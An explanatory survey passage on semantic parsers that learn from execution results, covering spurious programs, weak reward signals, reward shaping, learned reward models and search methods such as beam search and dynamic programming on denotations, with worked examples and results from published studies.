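# Learning what instructions mean from the results of carrying them out

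## What does it mean to learn an instruction's meaning from its result?

Semantic parsing is the branch of natural language processing that turns ordinary sentences into formal expressions a computer can run. Running the expression answers a question or carries out a command, such as moving a robot down a corridor or deleting a meeting from a calendar. Researchers at first trained these systems by giving them the right expression for each training sentence. Around 2010, some began to give only the result that the right expression would produce, and left the system to search for an expression that produces it. This saves a good deal of expert labour, but a wrong reading of a sentence can also produce the right result. Much of the research since then has tried to catch this error, which the older method did not have.

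### Programs and the worlds they run in

The formal expression is called a *program* because a machine executes it. Older papers call it a "logical form". A *semantic parser* produces the program from the sentence. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) uses the question "What is the largest prime less than 10?" as a running example. The correct program is max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), and running it gives 7.

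The *world* is the source of facts that a program runs on, such as a table, a database, an image, a simulated room or, for the question about primes, the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. The *denotation* of a program z in a world w, written ⟦z⟧_w, is the result when a machine runs z in w. The machine runs the program from the inside out. In the primes example, "primes" denotes the set of all primes, (−∞, 10) denotes the numbers below 10, ∩ keeps the numbers in both sets, which are {2, 3, 5, 7}, and max takes the largest, 7.

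On this view, understanding a sentence is different from knowing the facts, an idea that Liang traces to formal semantics, the logicians' study of meaning. Anyone can understand the question about primes without working out the answer. "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow", another of Liang's examples, calls for the same program on every calendar, though the program deletes different meetings on each. The result always depends on both the program and the particular world it runs in. A learner that gets only results has to infer from them which program the sentence calls for.

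### Two kinds of training data

The earliest systems ran on handwritten rules. LUNAR answered questions about a database of moon rocks, and SHRDLU moved toy blocks on command, but their rules proved hard to extend beyond a narrow domain. Later systems learned from examples instead. Zelle and Mooney trained a parser on annotated database queries in 1996, and in the following decade Zettlemoyer and Collins; Kate, Wong and Mooney; and others built parsers that learned from annotated programs.

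A training example of this older kind pairs the question about primes with the program max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)), while the newer kind pairs it with the result, 7. The older training set is a list of triples (x, w, z), where x is the sentence, w the world and z the program. The newer set replaces z with the result y, giving (x, w, y). *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2011) still includes the program, but as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the learner has to infer from the answer.

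Researchers gave up the annotated programs because the people who write them have to know the formal language, and few people do. *Driving Semantic Parsing from the World's Response* (Clarke, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2010) describes writing them as difficult and slow, and treats it as the main obstacle to larger parsers. Hand-labelling is also error-prone, according to the survey *Toward Code Generation* (Lee, Gottschlich and Roth, 2021). Ordinary crowd workers can supply answers, however, and Liang credits the switch to answers with datasets about ten times the size of the earlier ones.

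### A worked example

*Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The example is typical of WikiTableQuestions, a dataset that *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015) introduced. The dataset has 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. Crowd workers wrote the questions and, in a separate task, answered them from the tables. The dataset includes only answers that at least two workers agreed on, and its test questions are about tables that do not appear in training.

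The table in the example lists running results:

| Year | Event | Time | Position | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 400m | 47.12 | 2nd | Hungary |
| 2003 | 400m | 46.69 | 1st | Finland |
| 2005 | 400m | 46.62 | 11th | Germany |
| 2007 | relay | 182.05 | 1st | Thailand |
| 2008 | relay | 180.32 | 7th | China |

The question is "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" and the training data supply the answer, Thailand, with no program.

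One program that gives this answer, and whose steps match the meaning of the question, is R[Venue].argmax(Position.1st, Index). It is written in lambda DCS, a compact query language, and runs in three steps. Position.1st selects the rows whose Position cell holds "1st", which are the second and the fourth. Index numbers the rows from the top, and argmax keeps the selected row with the higher number, which is the fourth. R[Venue] then returns the Venue cell of that row, Thailand.

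If argmin replaces argmax, the program keeps the first of the two winning rows instead of the last and returns Finland. The recorded answer is Thailand, so the training data are evidence against this program.

Another program starts from the same two winning rows and picks the one with the longest time. The relay in Thailand took 182.05 seconds and the 400 metres in Finland took 46.69, so this program also returns Thailand. But the question isn't about race times, and the program is right only because the later win happened to be in a relay, which takes longer than a single lap.

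A program is *consistent* with a training example if it gives the recorded result in the recorded world, that is, if ⟦z⟧_w = y. The program that returns Finland is inconsistent. A consistent program is *correct* if it means what the sentence means and *spurious* otherwise, as with the program that goes by the greatest time.

A computer can test a program for consistency by running it and comparing its result with the given answer. This test cannot separate the correct program from the spurious one here, because both return Thailand on this table. The correct program alone captures what the sentence means, but the difference shows only when the facts change. Suppose the two winning rows swapped their entries under Event and Time, so that the relay win came in 2003. The last first place would still be in Thailand, and the correct program would still return Thailand, but the program that goes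 by the greatest time would return Finland. Pasupat and Liang rely on the fact that a spurious program eventually gives a wrong answer when the data change.

One sentence can have several correct programs. For instance, a program that picks the winning row with the latest year returns the same venue as the one that goes by row number, as long as the table is in date order. Spurious programs also take many forms, some much stranger than the one about times. One that Pasupat and Liang list takes the year in the last row, 2008, subtracts one, and returns the venue for 2007, which is again Thailand, even though the program never refers to "1st".

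The program that returned Finland correctly finds the first-place finishes, and its only mistake is in the choice between first and last. Judged by its result, it fails, while the program that subtracts a year from the bottom row succeeds. So a matching result does not measure how close a reading comes to the meaning of the sentence, and a learner that follows only results can move from a nearly correct reading to an absurd one.

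### Answers, final states and bare success

A result can be an answer, such as "Thailand." Researchers have also trained systems on the state the world should be in after a command is carried out, and on signals that indicate only success or failure.

When the learner is given a *correct answer*, it can run as many candidate programs as time allows and compare each output with that answer, without asking anyone for another judgement. This is the usual arrangement for questions about tables and databases.

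A *correct final state* serves the same purpose for commands. In *Weakly Supervised Learning of Semantic Parsers for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013) used navigation instructions such as "move forward twice to the chair". Each training example contains a sentence, a starting state and a validation function, which returns 1 if a sequence of actions is acceptable and 0 if it is not. They tried two such functions. One accepts only the exact sequence of actions in a recorded demonstration. The other checks only the agent's final grid coordinates and the direction it faces, so an agent that takes a detour still passes if it finishes on the right square facing the right way. Even a demonstration does not determine the program, because many programs produce the same actions.

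A spurious program, one that gets the right result by the wrong steps, can match a final state just as it can match an answer. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) describes a row of people in coloured hats and shirts, and a sentence in which "the man in the yellow hat" moves just to the left of a woman dressed in blue. The label is the new arrangement of the row. A correct program finds the man by his hat and the destination by the woman's shirt. A spurious one moves whoever has a red shirt to position 1, which yields the same arrangement. From that program a parser would learn that "man in the yellow hat" refers to somebody in a red shirt, and it would repeat the mistake in scenes where the man in the yellow hat wears green.

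The *bare success signal* carries the least information. Clarke and colleagues trained a parser on questions about US geography, such as "What is the largest state that borders Texas?", with feedback of +1 if the program's response was the desired one (here, New Mexico) and −1 otherwise. In a maze example from *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019), a blind agent receives the text "Right Up Up Right" and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal. Going right, up, up, right reaches the goal, but so does going up, right, right, up, which uses the same moves in the wrong order, and so does a path that begins with a pointless step to the left. Because all three earn 1, such rewards do not distinguish "between purposeful and accidental success", as Agarwal and colleagues put it.

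A known answer or final state can always be turned into a bare success signal by checking whether the program's result matches it. Agarwal and colleagues define their reward this way, as a function that uses side information, either the answer to the question or the coordinates of the goal, to return a 1 or a 0. Recovering the answer from the success signal is harder, because after a failure a learner with only that signal can rule out the result it just produced but isn't told the right one.

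It is less clear than the early papers suggest who could supply these signals outside the laboratory. Clarke and colleagues argue that any user could, because judging a response takes no expertise. This seems right for commands, since a person who sends a robot to a chair can usually see whether it arrived. But people mostly ask questions when they do not know the answer, so they may not be able to judge the response. *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (2019) raises this objection to training on answers: the annotator no longer has to write the database query, but does have to know what the query should return. In the geography experiments, a dataset of stored answers can stand in for the user, but somebody had to work out those answers beforehand.

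Researchers now train language models in the same way, and call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An automatic check compares the model's final answer with a known one, or runs its code against tests, and the reward depends on the outcome. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) observes that this defines success but leaves open how the model achieves it. The models most similar to the older parsers are those that write database queries. *Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common reward for these models, which is 1 when the query returns the same output as the annotators' own query and 0 otherwise.

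## Can a system learn to follow instructions when told only whether it succeeded?

Branavan, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, trained a system to follow Microsoft help articles by clicking and typing in a running copy of Windows 2000. They also trained it to solve a puzzle game by following written tutorials. The system needed no demonstrations of the right clicks or moves. It tried out interpretations of the text and received a numerical reward for each attempt. It learned to choose about two thirds of the individual Windows actions correctly, although its reward for Windows was a weaker signal than a report of success.

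### From words to clicks

One of the help articles contains the instruction "click Run, and press OK after typing secpol.msc in the open box". It calls for three actions but mentions the last two in reverse order, since the typing has to come before the click on OK.

An *action* has three parts: a command (left-click, right-click, double-click or type-into), the command's parameters, such as the button to click or the text to type, and the words that the system takes to describe the action. The system assigns words that describe no action to an empty command. The *state* consists of the objects on the screen, the document, the number of the current sentence and the words already used. After each action, the screen changes and the system crosses off the words it has used. When none are left, it moves to the next sentence. The system had about 27 possible actions at each step, so a document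 of ten actions allows about 200 trillion sequences.

The policy, the probability distribution over the next action, is log-linear:

p(a | s; θ) = exp(θ · φ(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(θ · φ(s, a′))

Here φ(s, a) is a list of features of taking action a in state s, and there are 4,438 of them for Windows. One measures how closely a word resembles the label of an object on the screen. Others record whether a certain word occurs with a certain command, so training can connect the word "typing" with the command type-into. θ holds a weight for each feature, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

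Training starts from small random weights. For each document the system draws an action from the policy, executes it, observes the new screen and repeats this to the end. The resulting record of states and actions, h = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ), is a *sampled history*. It earns a reward r(h), and the weights change as follows:

θ ← θ + r(h) Σ_t [φ(s_t, a_t) − Σ_a′ p(a′ | s_t; θ) φ(s_t, a′)]

The bracket is the features of the chosen action minus the average features of all available actions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the system can click either of two equally likely buttons, and only one has a label that matches a word in the sentence. If it clicks that one, the bracket for the matching feature is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A reward of 1 raises the feature's weight by 0.5, and a reward of −1 lowers it by the same amount.

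This is a *policy-gradient* method: its updates follow an estimate of the slope of the expected reward. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of Windows' responses. Only the choice probabilities depend on θ, so the response probabilities drop out of the slope and the system can learn without a model of how Windows works. But the same r(h) multiplies the bracket for every action in the history, so if a history contains one wrong click and still gets a good reward, the wrong click becomes more likely along with the right ones.

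### The reward on Windows

Branavan and colleagues base the reward for following a help article on whether the system can get from one sentence to the next. Whether the computer problem was gone at the end would be a more natural reward, but checking this automatically is itself a hard problem. At least one word in each new sentence has to match the label of an object on the screen, allowing for small differences in spelling. If no word matches, the system has probably misread an earlier sentence, and the sequence of actions earns −1. Otherwise the reward is positive, rising with the share of words that the system has turned into commands and falling with the number of actions.

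The researchers knew that this check had false positives, since a sentence can match the screen by chance after a wrong turn. An instruction to press OK, for example, would pass in almost any dialogue box. They argued that a reward only has to correlate with the quality of the actions. In the Windows experiment, then, the system learned from a rough sign that it was still on track, and that sign relied on help articles tending to use the same words as the buttons.

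The puzzle game, Crossblock, did allow a real test of success. The player clears a grid of squares by drawing straight lines, each of which must cross an exact number of squares. A history that ends in an unsolvable position earns −1. A solved puzzle earns a positive reward proportional to the share of the tutorial's words that the system has attached to moves.

### How well it learned

The researchers split 128 Windows help articles into 70 for training, 18 for tuning and 40 for testing. They also had 50 puzzle tutorials, and averaged results over five different splits of 40 for training and 10 for testing. For comparison, they trained the same model with the same algorithm on hand-annotated action sequences, giving a reward of 1 if the history matched the annotation and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the probability of the annotated sequence, so maximising it amounts to supervised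 learning. In a third version, they annotated 20 of the 70 Windows training articles, or 10 of the 40 training tutorials, and used the environment's reward for the rest.

| Training signal | Windows: actions correct | Windows: whole documents correct | Puzzle: actions correct | Puzzle: whole documents correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward only | 64.7% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 45.3% |
| Some documents annotated | 72.3% | 47.5% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
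| All documents annotated | 75.6% | 52.5% | 63.2% | 63.0% |

The system learned a good deal from the rough check on Windows. A simple rule that left-clicks each object as the sentence names it gets 28.7% of actions and 10% of documents right. Annotating 20 articles then closed about 70% of the remaining gap in actions. The document scores are less certain, because they correspond to 15, 19 and 21 of the 40 test articles, and neither increase was statistically significant. They are also low throughout, since an article needs about ten actions and one wrong action makes the whole article count as a failure.

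### Taking the text away

Branavan and colleagues also trained a version that could not read the tutorials, and it still solved 34% of the puzzles. This test works only for the game, because the game's goal is always to empty the grid, while a help article's goal appears only in its text.

The 34% measures something different from the 45.3% in the table. A puzzle counts as *solved* if any sequence of moves empties the grid, while a document counts as *correct* only if every move matches the annotators' sequence. A system that solves a puzzle with different moves is therefore scored as incorrect. Provided that the annotated sequences solve their puzzles, the system that read the tutorials solved at least 45.3%, and possibly many more. If both figures come from the same puzzles, reading the tutorials raised the share solved by at least 11 percentage points. The researchers' conclusion that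 the text helped is sound, though the size of the benefit is unknown.

A system that never saw the text solved 34% of the puzzles, so a solved puzzle is also only limited evidence of understanding. Even a perfect reader that solved every puzzle would succeed only about three times as often. The reward included a bonus for using the tutorial's words, but the bonus depended on how many words the system attached to moves, not on whether those words described the moves.

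More direct evidence shows that the system could make the right moves while misreading the text. The researchers took the documents in which every action was correct and measured the percentage of words the system had matched to the actions those words described. On the puzzles, the figure was 68.6% with environment reward and 86.9% with full annotation, so the system trained with environment reward misplaced nearly a third of the words even when all its moves were right. On Windows, the figure was 81.9% with environment reward, and adding 20 annotated articles raised it to 98.9%, almost the level of full annotation. A few annotations improved the reading of the text more than one would expect from the action scores.

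### Yes or no from a database

Clarke and colleagues' parser for questions about US geography received a cleaner signal, since its +1 or −1 depended on the answer itself. The parser scores each candidate program by a weighted sum of features and chooses the one that scores highest. The features measure, for example, how similar a word is to the name of a database function and how close two words are in the grammar of the sentence. The researchers tried two ways of learning the weights.

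In the *direct* approach, the parser picks its best program for every training question. Each program, labelled good or bad according to the feedback, becomes a training example for an ordinary classifier. The classifier's weights become the parser's new weights, and the cycle repeats until no new examples appear.

The *aggressive* approach keeps only the programs that earned +1. It treats each as the right program for its question and trains the parser to score it above all the alternatives, including those it has never tried. The parser learns more from each success this way, but an accidental success does more harm, because when a spurious program earns +1, training lowers the correct program's score along with all the others.

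Each parser was trained on 250 questions and tested on 250 new ones. The direct approach answered 69.2% of the new questions correctly and the aggressive approach 73.2%, compared with 80.4% for the same model trained on annotated programs. Before any learning, the parser answered 22.2% of the training questions correctly.

These scores count correct answers, so a spurious program that returns the right state or river still counts, and the experiment does not show how often that happened. The parser also started with a small dictionary that linked database terms to English words, and the researchers used the feedback to help choose its starting weights. The feedback came from running the dataset's annotated programs to get the right answers, although the parser never saw those programs.

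### The right place by the wrong program

Artzi and Zettlemoyer's parser for navigation instructions learned with either of two validation functions, one for full demonstrations and one for final positions. They scored both the results and the programs.

The parser began with 141 dictionary entries that the researchers wrote by hand for 12 sets of instructions. For each training sentence, it proposes meanings for more words and phrases, often close to 100,000. It discards the unlikely ones, then builds programs with the rest and runs them. It adds a new meaning to the dictionary only if that meaning occurs in the best-scoring program that the validation function accepts. It then shifts its weights towards accepted programs and away from rejected ones that scored too well.

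On a cleaned-up set of test instructions, the parser trained on final positions carried out 77.6% of single instructions correctly, compared with 78.6% for the parser trained on full demonstrations. Artzi and Zettlemoyer also wrote the correct programs for 105 of the test sentences. The parser trained on final positions produced the correct program for 44% of these, and the one trained on demonstrations did so for 51%. Training without demonstrations therefore lowered accuracy by one percentage point in carrying out instructions and by seven in producing programs, so checking only where the agent ended up would have missed most of the loss.

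The seven points are a rough figure, because the 44% is an average over five training runs that varied considerably. Not all the other programs are spurious, either. The score requires an exact match with the annotation, so it can count a harmless variant as an error. The researchers attribute the difference between results and programs to the complexity of their formal language and to redundancy in the instructions. If a room has only one chair, for instance, a program for "the chair in the corner" can leave out the corner and still reach the chair.

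Despite the weak signal, the parser trained on final positions completed 30.9% of whole routes in the original, noisier collection of instructions. The best earlier systems completed about 20%.

### When success is too rare to learn from

A system can't learn much from a reward for success if it never succeeds. Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017) faced this problem in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent moves blocks on a simulated table that holds up to 20 of them. The agent sees the table as an image and gets an instruction such as "Place Toyota block just to the right of The SRI Block", where the names refer to logos on the blocks. At each step it can stop or push one block a short way in one of four directions, which makes 81 possible actions, and a task takes about 15 steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it stops with the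 blocks in the right places. It loses 1 if it stops with them in the wrong places or tries an impossible move, and every other step brings a small penalty. An agent that starts out moving at random hardly ever reaches the goal, so it gets almost only penalties.

The remedy was *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for progress. One added term is

F = φ(s′) − φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and φ is the distance to the goal with a minus sign. (This φ has nothing to do with the features in the Windows system.) A step towards the goal earns a reward, and an equal step away costs as much. Over a whole run the intermediate values cancel and leave φ(end) − φ(start), so the agent cannot profit by going back and forth. A second term rewards the agent for copying a demonstration when it is close to a state that the demonstration passed through.

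Shaping of this kind provably leaves the ranking of policies unchanged when the agent maximises its total reward. Misra and colleagues instead had their agent maximise the immediate reward at each step, which takes less data. The proof did not cover that case, so they relied on experiments.

In the final test, the agent left the blocks an average of 3.78 block widths from the goal, compared with 4.95 for an agent trained only to imitate the demonstrations and 6.23 for one that stopped immediately. But the method's success depended on demonstrations. On the development set, which the researchers used to compare versions, an agent that learned from goal states alone left the blocks 5.45 block widths away, not much better than the 5.95 for doing nothing. Providing demonstrations for an eighth of the training examples produced most of the improvement.

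The agent also often came close to the goal but failed to stop, and in 55% of the development runs it used up all 40 permitted steps. The researchers attribute this to the agent rarely having been at a goal during training, which gave it little chance to learn what to do there. A reward for the final position also ignores the path, but few of these instructions specified one. Of 100 that the researchers sampled, 92 described where the block should end up.

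In 2025 and 2026, developers usually apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text, and often images, so that its early attempts succeed often enough for the model to learn from them.

### Learning what counts as success

Learning from success alone still requires someone to write a program that checks whether the instruction was carried out. For "build an L-like shape from red blocks", the check has to accept an L in any position and orientation, wherever the blue blocks are. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a second neural network to do the checking. Their *reward model* takes an instruction c and a state s and estimates the probability D(c, s) that the state fulfils the instruction. The agent receives a reward of 1 when this probability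 exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

The reward model learns from pairs of instructions and finished states as positive examples, and from the states the agent reaches as negative ones. But a good agent reaches many states that fulfil the instruction, and the training labels these as failures too. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the agent's states by the reward model's output, D, and left the highest-ranked out of the negative examples. In their first task, discarding the top 75% worked best. When they discarded fewer, the agent learned faster at first but later got worse. Discarding too many also hurts training, because the failures that look most like successes are the most instructive negative examples.

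In that first task, the agent had to arrange coloured blocks in spatial relations, following instructions in a formal notation instead of English. It succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, against 99.9% for the best agent trained with a handwritten reward, and did equally well on instructions it had not seen in training. It had to work out from the examples that "north from" meant the square immediately above, though the phrase could also describe a more distant block. With 8,000 examples its success rate was 60%, and the best results needed more than 100,000.

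Early in training, 20 to 50% of the rewards were false positives, depending on how many states the researchers discarded. They suggest that this leniency may have helped, because it gave the agent easy targets at first and harder ones as the reward model improved. But the check for the Windows articles stayed the same throughout training, so it kept making the same mistakes.

In another experiment, researchers made the red square blocks immovable after training. Success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Further practice, with rewards from the old reward model, brought it back to 69%. The reward model's ability to recognize a finished task was still useful after the agent's method of completing it had stopped working.

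The second task was to build shapes such as the L, and the researchers wrote no reward for it. They judged the final states of 200 episodes by eye and found the right shape in 58%. The agent succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks on the grid, but in only 24% with eight blocks, half of them the wrong colour. In the failed episodes, it generally moved towards the right shape until the other blocks got in its way, and it could not recover. A failure is therefore weak evidence that the agent misread the instruction.

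## How does a learner find programs that give the right result?

A parser that learns from results can't learn from an example until it finds a program that gives the right result. Trying every program is usually impossible, even when the world is only a row of people on a stage.

### The size of the search

*Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections* (Long, Pasupat and Liang, 2016) introduced SCONE, the dataset that the scene with the man in the yellow hat is based on. It has three domains. In Scene, people in coloured shirts, some with hats, enter and leave a stage with ten positions, move along it and trade hats. In Alchemy, the commands are to pour, drain and mix coloured chemicals in seven beakers. In Tangrams, they are to add, remove and swap shapes in a row.

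To collect the data, the researchers had a computer generate random sequences of five actions and asked crowd workers to describe each change. An example consists of a starting state, five sentences and the states that follow. Each domain has between 4,400 and 5,000 examples. Many sentences, such as "he moves back" or "mix", make sense only in light of earlier ones.

Guu and colleagues count more than 10^15 well-formed programs in Scene. A program can pick out the same person by shirt, hat or position, and it can describe the destination in as many ways. These choices multiply from one command to the next, so a thousand possible programs for each of five commands would give 10^15. Consistent programs are rare among all programs, but Guu and colleagues still found at least 1,600 for the average example, almost all of them spurious.

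SCONE records the state after every command, so researchers can make the search easier by training on one or two commands at a time. But the search can be large even for a single command. Long and colleagues' most detailed parser, which records which words each part of a program comes from, generates 1,216,140 partial programs for "Pour the last green beaker into beaker 2". Without the links to words, the number drops to 7,047. It drops to 349 when the parser also replaces each description with the object it refers to, so that every way of describing beaker 3 becomes "beaker 3".

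Using the smallest search space instead of the space of 7,047 raised accuracy on test examples with five commands from 3.7% to 52.3% in Alchemy and from 1.7% to 14.7% in Scene. But a parser that works this way has to connect "the last green beaker" directly to a particular beaker, with no intermediate step for "green" or "last", and it cannot express "repeat the first step". In Tangrams, where people refer to objects only by position and often refer back to earlier steps, the two parsers did about equally well.

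### How beam search loses the right program

The usual way to search a space this large is *beam search*, which builds programs one token at a time and keeps a fixed number of partial programs, B, at each step. Guu and colleagues write the arguments of a program before its functions, so the correct program for the man in the yellow hat is:

yellow hasHat blue hasShirt leftOf move

The search first scores every possible opening token with the policy and keeps the best B. It extends each of these with every possible next token, keeps the best B results, and repeats this until the programs are complete. The learner then runs the complete programs and checks which produce the recorded state.

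The search can't use the recorded state to judge a program until the program is complete. The fragment "yellow hasHat" denotes the people in yellow hats, but the final arrangement of the row doesn't show whether the program should refer to them. The search keeps or drops the fragment based only on the policy's score, and at the start of training the policy is close to random. If the search drops "yellow" at the first step, it cannot find any program that begins with it.

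Long and colleagues examined 60 wrong predictions from the parser with the space of 7,047 and attributed 47% of them to the right program being dropped from the beam, even though the beam held 500 candidates within each sentence, cut to five between sentences. For the parser with the space of 349, the share was 15%, but half of its errors came from misinterpreting references to earlier commands.

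### Dynamic programming on denotations

Pasupat and Liang found a way to search without discarding programs by score. Their method, *dynamic programming on denotations*, works because a table allows far fewer results than programs. A table with five rows, such as the one with the running results, has only 32 possible sets of rows. Thousands of different programs may select rows from it, but each returns one of those 32 sets.

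The method sorts partial programs into *cells*, and each cell has three labels:

- The *category* is the kind of thing the partial program stands for. It can be a set, a relation such as a table column, or a map, which attaches a value to each member of a set.
- The *size* is the number of rules the parser has applied to build the partial program from its basic pieces.
- The *denotation* is the partial program's result on the table.

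Pasupat and Liang's earlier parser also used cells, but labelled them only by category and size and pruned each cell to a fixed number of programs. Adding the denotation to the label groups programs that give the same result.

For "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", the method builds the correct program as follows:

| Step | Category | Size | Denotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the rows with "1st" under Position | Set | 1 | second and fourth rows |
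| Turn the set into a map | Map | 2 | each row paired with itself |
| Attach row numbers | Map | 3 | each row paired with its number |
| Keep the row with the highest number | Set | 4 | fourth row |
| Look up the venue | Set | 5 | Thailand |

Another partial program selects the relay races, in the fourth and fifth rows, and keeps the upper one. Like the correct partial program, it has category Set, size 4 and the fourth row as its denotation, so the two belong in the same cell. Looking up the venue turns both into programs that return Thailand, although the relay program is spurious.

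Programs with the same denotation can safely share a cell only if every rule is *denotationally invariant*, meaning that the denotation of what a rule builds depends only on the denotations of its parts. "Look up the venue" meets this condition because it needs only the row, regardless of how the program found it. A rule that returned the longer of two partial programs would break it, because programs in the same cell would then lead to different results.

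The search makes two passes. In the first, it fills the cells from the smallest size upwards but keeps only one program in each. It might keep the program about relays and throw away the one about first places. Because of invariance, that one program is enough to work out which further cells the search can reach. In the second pass, the search picks out the cells that contain the recorded answer, Thailand, and traces back every combination of cells and rules that leads to them, including those whose programs it threw away.

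In the second pass, the search builds the programs again, using only the combinations that lead to Thailand, and this time it keeps all of them. It skips the cell for any result whose partial programs can never become a program that returns Thailand. The program about first places reappears in this pass.

Over 14,152 training questions, the first pass created an average of about 153,000 cells per question, and the second created about 2,000, or 98.7% fewer. The search found an average of about 25,000 consistent programs per question.

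To check whether the programs found by the search included the correct one, Pasupat and Liang tried to write programs by hand for 300 questions and succeeded for 84%. Dynamic programming found the handwritten program for 76% of the 300, while beam search with a trained model found it for 53.7%. Both methods used the same rules, so the difference comes from the search. The paper's abstract instead compares the 76% with 53.5%, the share the 2015 parser could reach. That parser had narrower rules, which allowed some operations only when the question contained certain words. This kept the search small but excluded many correct programs.

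The search is guaranteed to be complete only for programs that the rules can build, up to size 7, and Pasupat and Liang restricted a few rules that would have produced too many different results. The search also needs the answer to trace programs back from it, so it can prepare training data but cannot answer a new question. Even with a complete list, the learner must choose between 25,000 programs. Pasupat and Liang narrowed the list by running the programs on altered tables.

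Choosing the correct program from those that give the right result is hard even in arithmetic. Li, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Logical Parsing from Natural Language Based on a Neural Translation Model*, trained a network on phrases such as "five plus three times two", giving it only the answer, 11. They used dynamic programming to find the expressions with the right value, filtered these by comparing them with seven solved examples, and trained the network on the one it scored highest. Only about 45% of the chosen expressions were correct. The network reached 72.7% accuracy on new phrases, compared with 100% for the same network trained on the correct expressions. The training data evidently contained enough correct expressions for the network to do better than its own choices, but incomplete search cannot explain the remaining gap.

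### Why the search finds short spurious programs first

Most searches have to rely on the policy, which favours short programs even before it has learned anything. The spurious program for the man in the yellow hat has only four tokens:

red hasShirt 1 move

Suppose the spurious program has four tokens, the correct program has six, and ten tokens are equally likely at every step. A single random attempt then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the spurious program and a 1 in a million chance of producing the correct one, so the search is 100 times as likely to produce the spurious program.

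Training then widens this lead. Once the search has found the spurious program, the update raises its probability and lowers that of the others, including the correct program, which the search has not found. The next search uses the updated policy, so it is even more likely to find the spurious program again. Guu and colleagues describe this as the rich getting richer. Better exploration alone does not solve the separate problem of how strongly each success should count in the update.

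To fix the search, Guu and colleagues use *randomised beam search*, which fills the B places in the beam one at a time. For each place, it takes a random candidate from the remaining pool with probability ε, and the highest-scoring one otherwise, so a fragment with a very low score has some chance of surviving. Like ordinary beam search, it also has room for B − 1 other programs when one program has nearly all the probability, whereas repeatedly drawing whole programs from the policy would mostly return that one.

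They compared the two kinds of beam search on SCONE. The scores are the percentage of five-command test examples in which the parser reached the right final state, and each is the median of five training runs:

| Beam size | Noise (ε) | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | none | 23.2 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| 128 | none | 46.4 | 28.6 | 13.9 |
| 32 | 0.05 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 23.0 |
| 32 | 0.15 | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
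| 32 | 0.25 | 48.6 | 27.3 | 35.7 |

With ε at 0.15, a beam of 32 did better in all three domains than an ordinary beam four times as wide. The amount of noise matters, since the wide beam did slightly better than the narrow one with ε at 0.05 in Alchemy and with ε at 0.25 in Tangrams. In Scene, which has the most complex programs, widening the ordinary beam lowered accuracy. A wider beam adds the candidates the policy ranks next, which helps little when the ranking is wrong. Noise can bring in candidates ranked much lower.

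### Leaving out impossible programs

A search can also keep meaningless programs, such as one that counts a colour, out of its beam. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2017) does this with a stack of expected types. Its programs determine whether a sentence about an image, such as "One tower has a yellow base", is true, so the stack starts with the true-or-false type, and the first token must return a value of that type. If the parser chooses EqualInt, which tests whether two numbers are equal, the stack then requires two numbers. The token "1" can supply the first and "Count" the second, and "Count" in turn requires a set of objects. The parser cannot choose "yellow" where a number is required, however highly the network scores it.

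Krishnamurthy, Dasigi and Gardner (2017), in *Neural Semantic Parsing with Type Constraints for Semi-Structured Tables*, measured how much type constraints improve accuracy on WikiTableQuestions. Their parser answered 42.7% of the development questions correctly. Without types, the same network got 31.3% when it wrote programs token by token, and 31.6% when it also had help matching parentheses. Only about 7% of the programs from the untyped versions failed to run, too few to explain the gap. The researchers suggest that an untyped network has to use part of its capacity to learn which combinations are legal, leaving less for the meaning of the question.

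Types don't rule out spurious programs that are well formed. For example, the program that uses running time to find the last first-place finish compares numbers and returns a venue, as a correct program might.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also did the hardest part of the search before training. They used dynamic programming on denotations to find consistent programs and kept the 100 shortest for each question, because training a neural network on thousands of programs per question would have been too slow. Keeping only the shortest program gave 39.7% accuracy, and keeping 50 gave 43.1%. Judging by answers alone, a preference for short programs seems to do much less harm here than in Guu and colleagues' example.

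### From short programs to long ones

Short programs can also help a learner find longer ones. In *Iterative Search for Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Dasigi, Gardner and colleagues (2019) first tried every program that their grammar could build in ten steps, and trained a parser on programs from this search that gave the right result. Trying every longer program would have taken too much computation, so they used the parser to guide a beam search for programs of up to 12 steps. They then trained a new parser on what this search found, and repeated the process, raising the limit by two steps each time.

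They tested this on the image sentences that Goldman and colleagues had used. Each answer is either true or false, so half of all valid programs give the right answer for any one image. Most of the sentences come with four images, and both groups accepted a program only if it gave the right answer for all of them. A random program does so about one time in 16.

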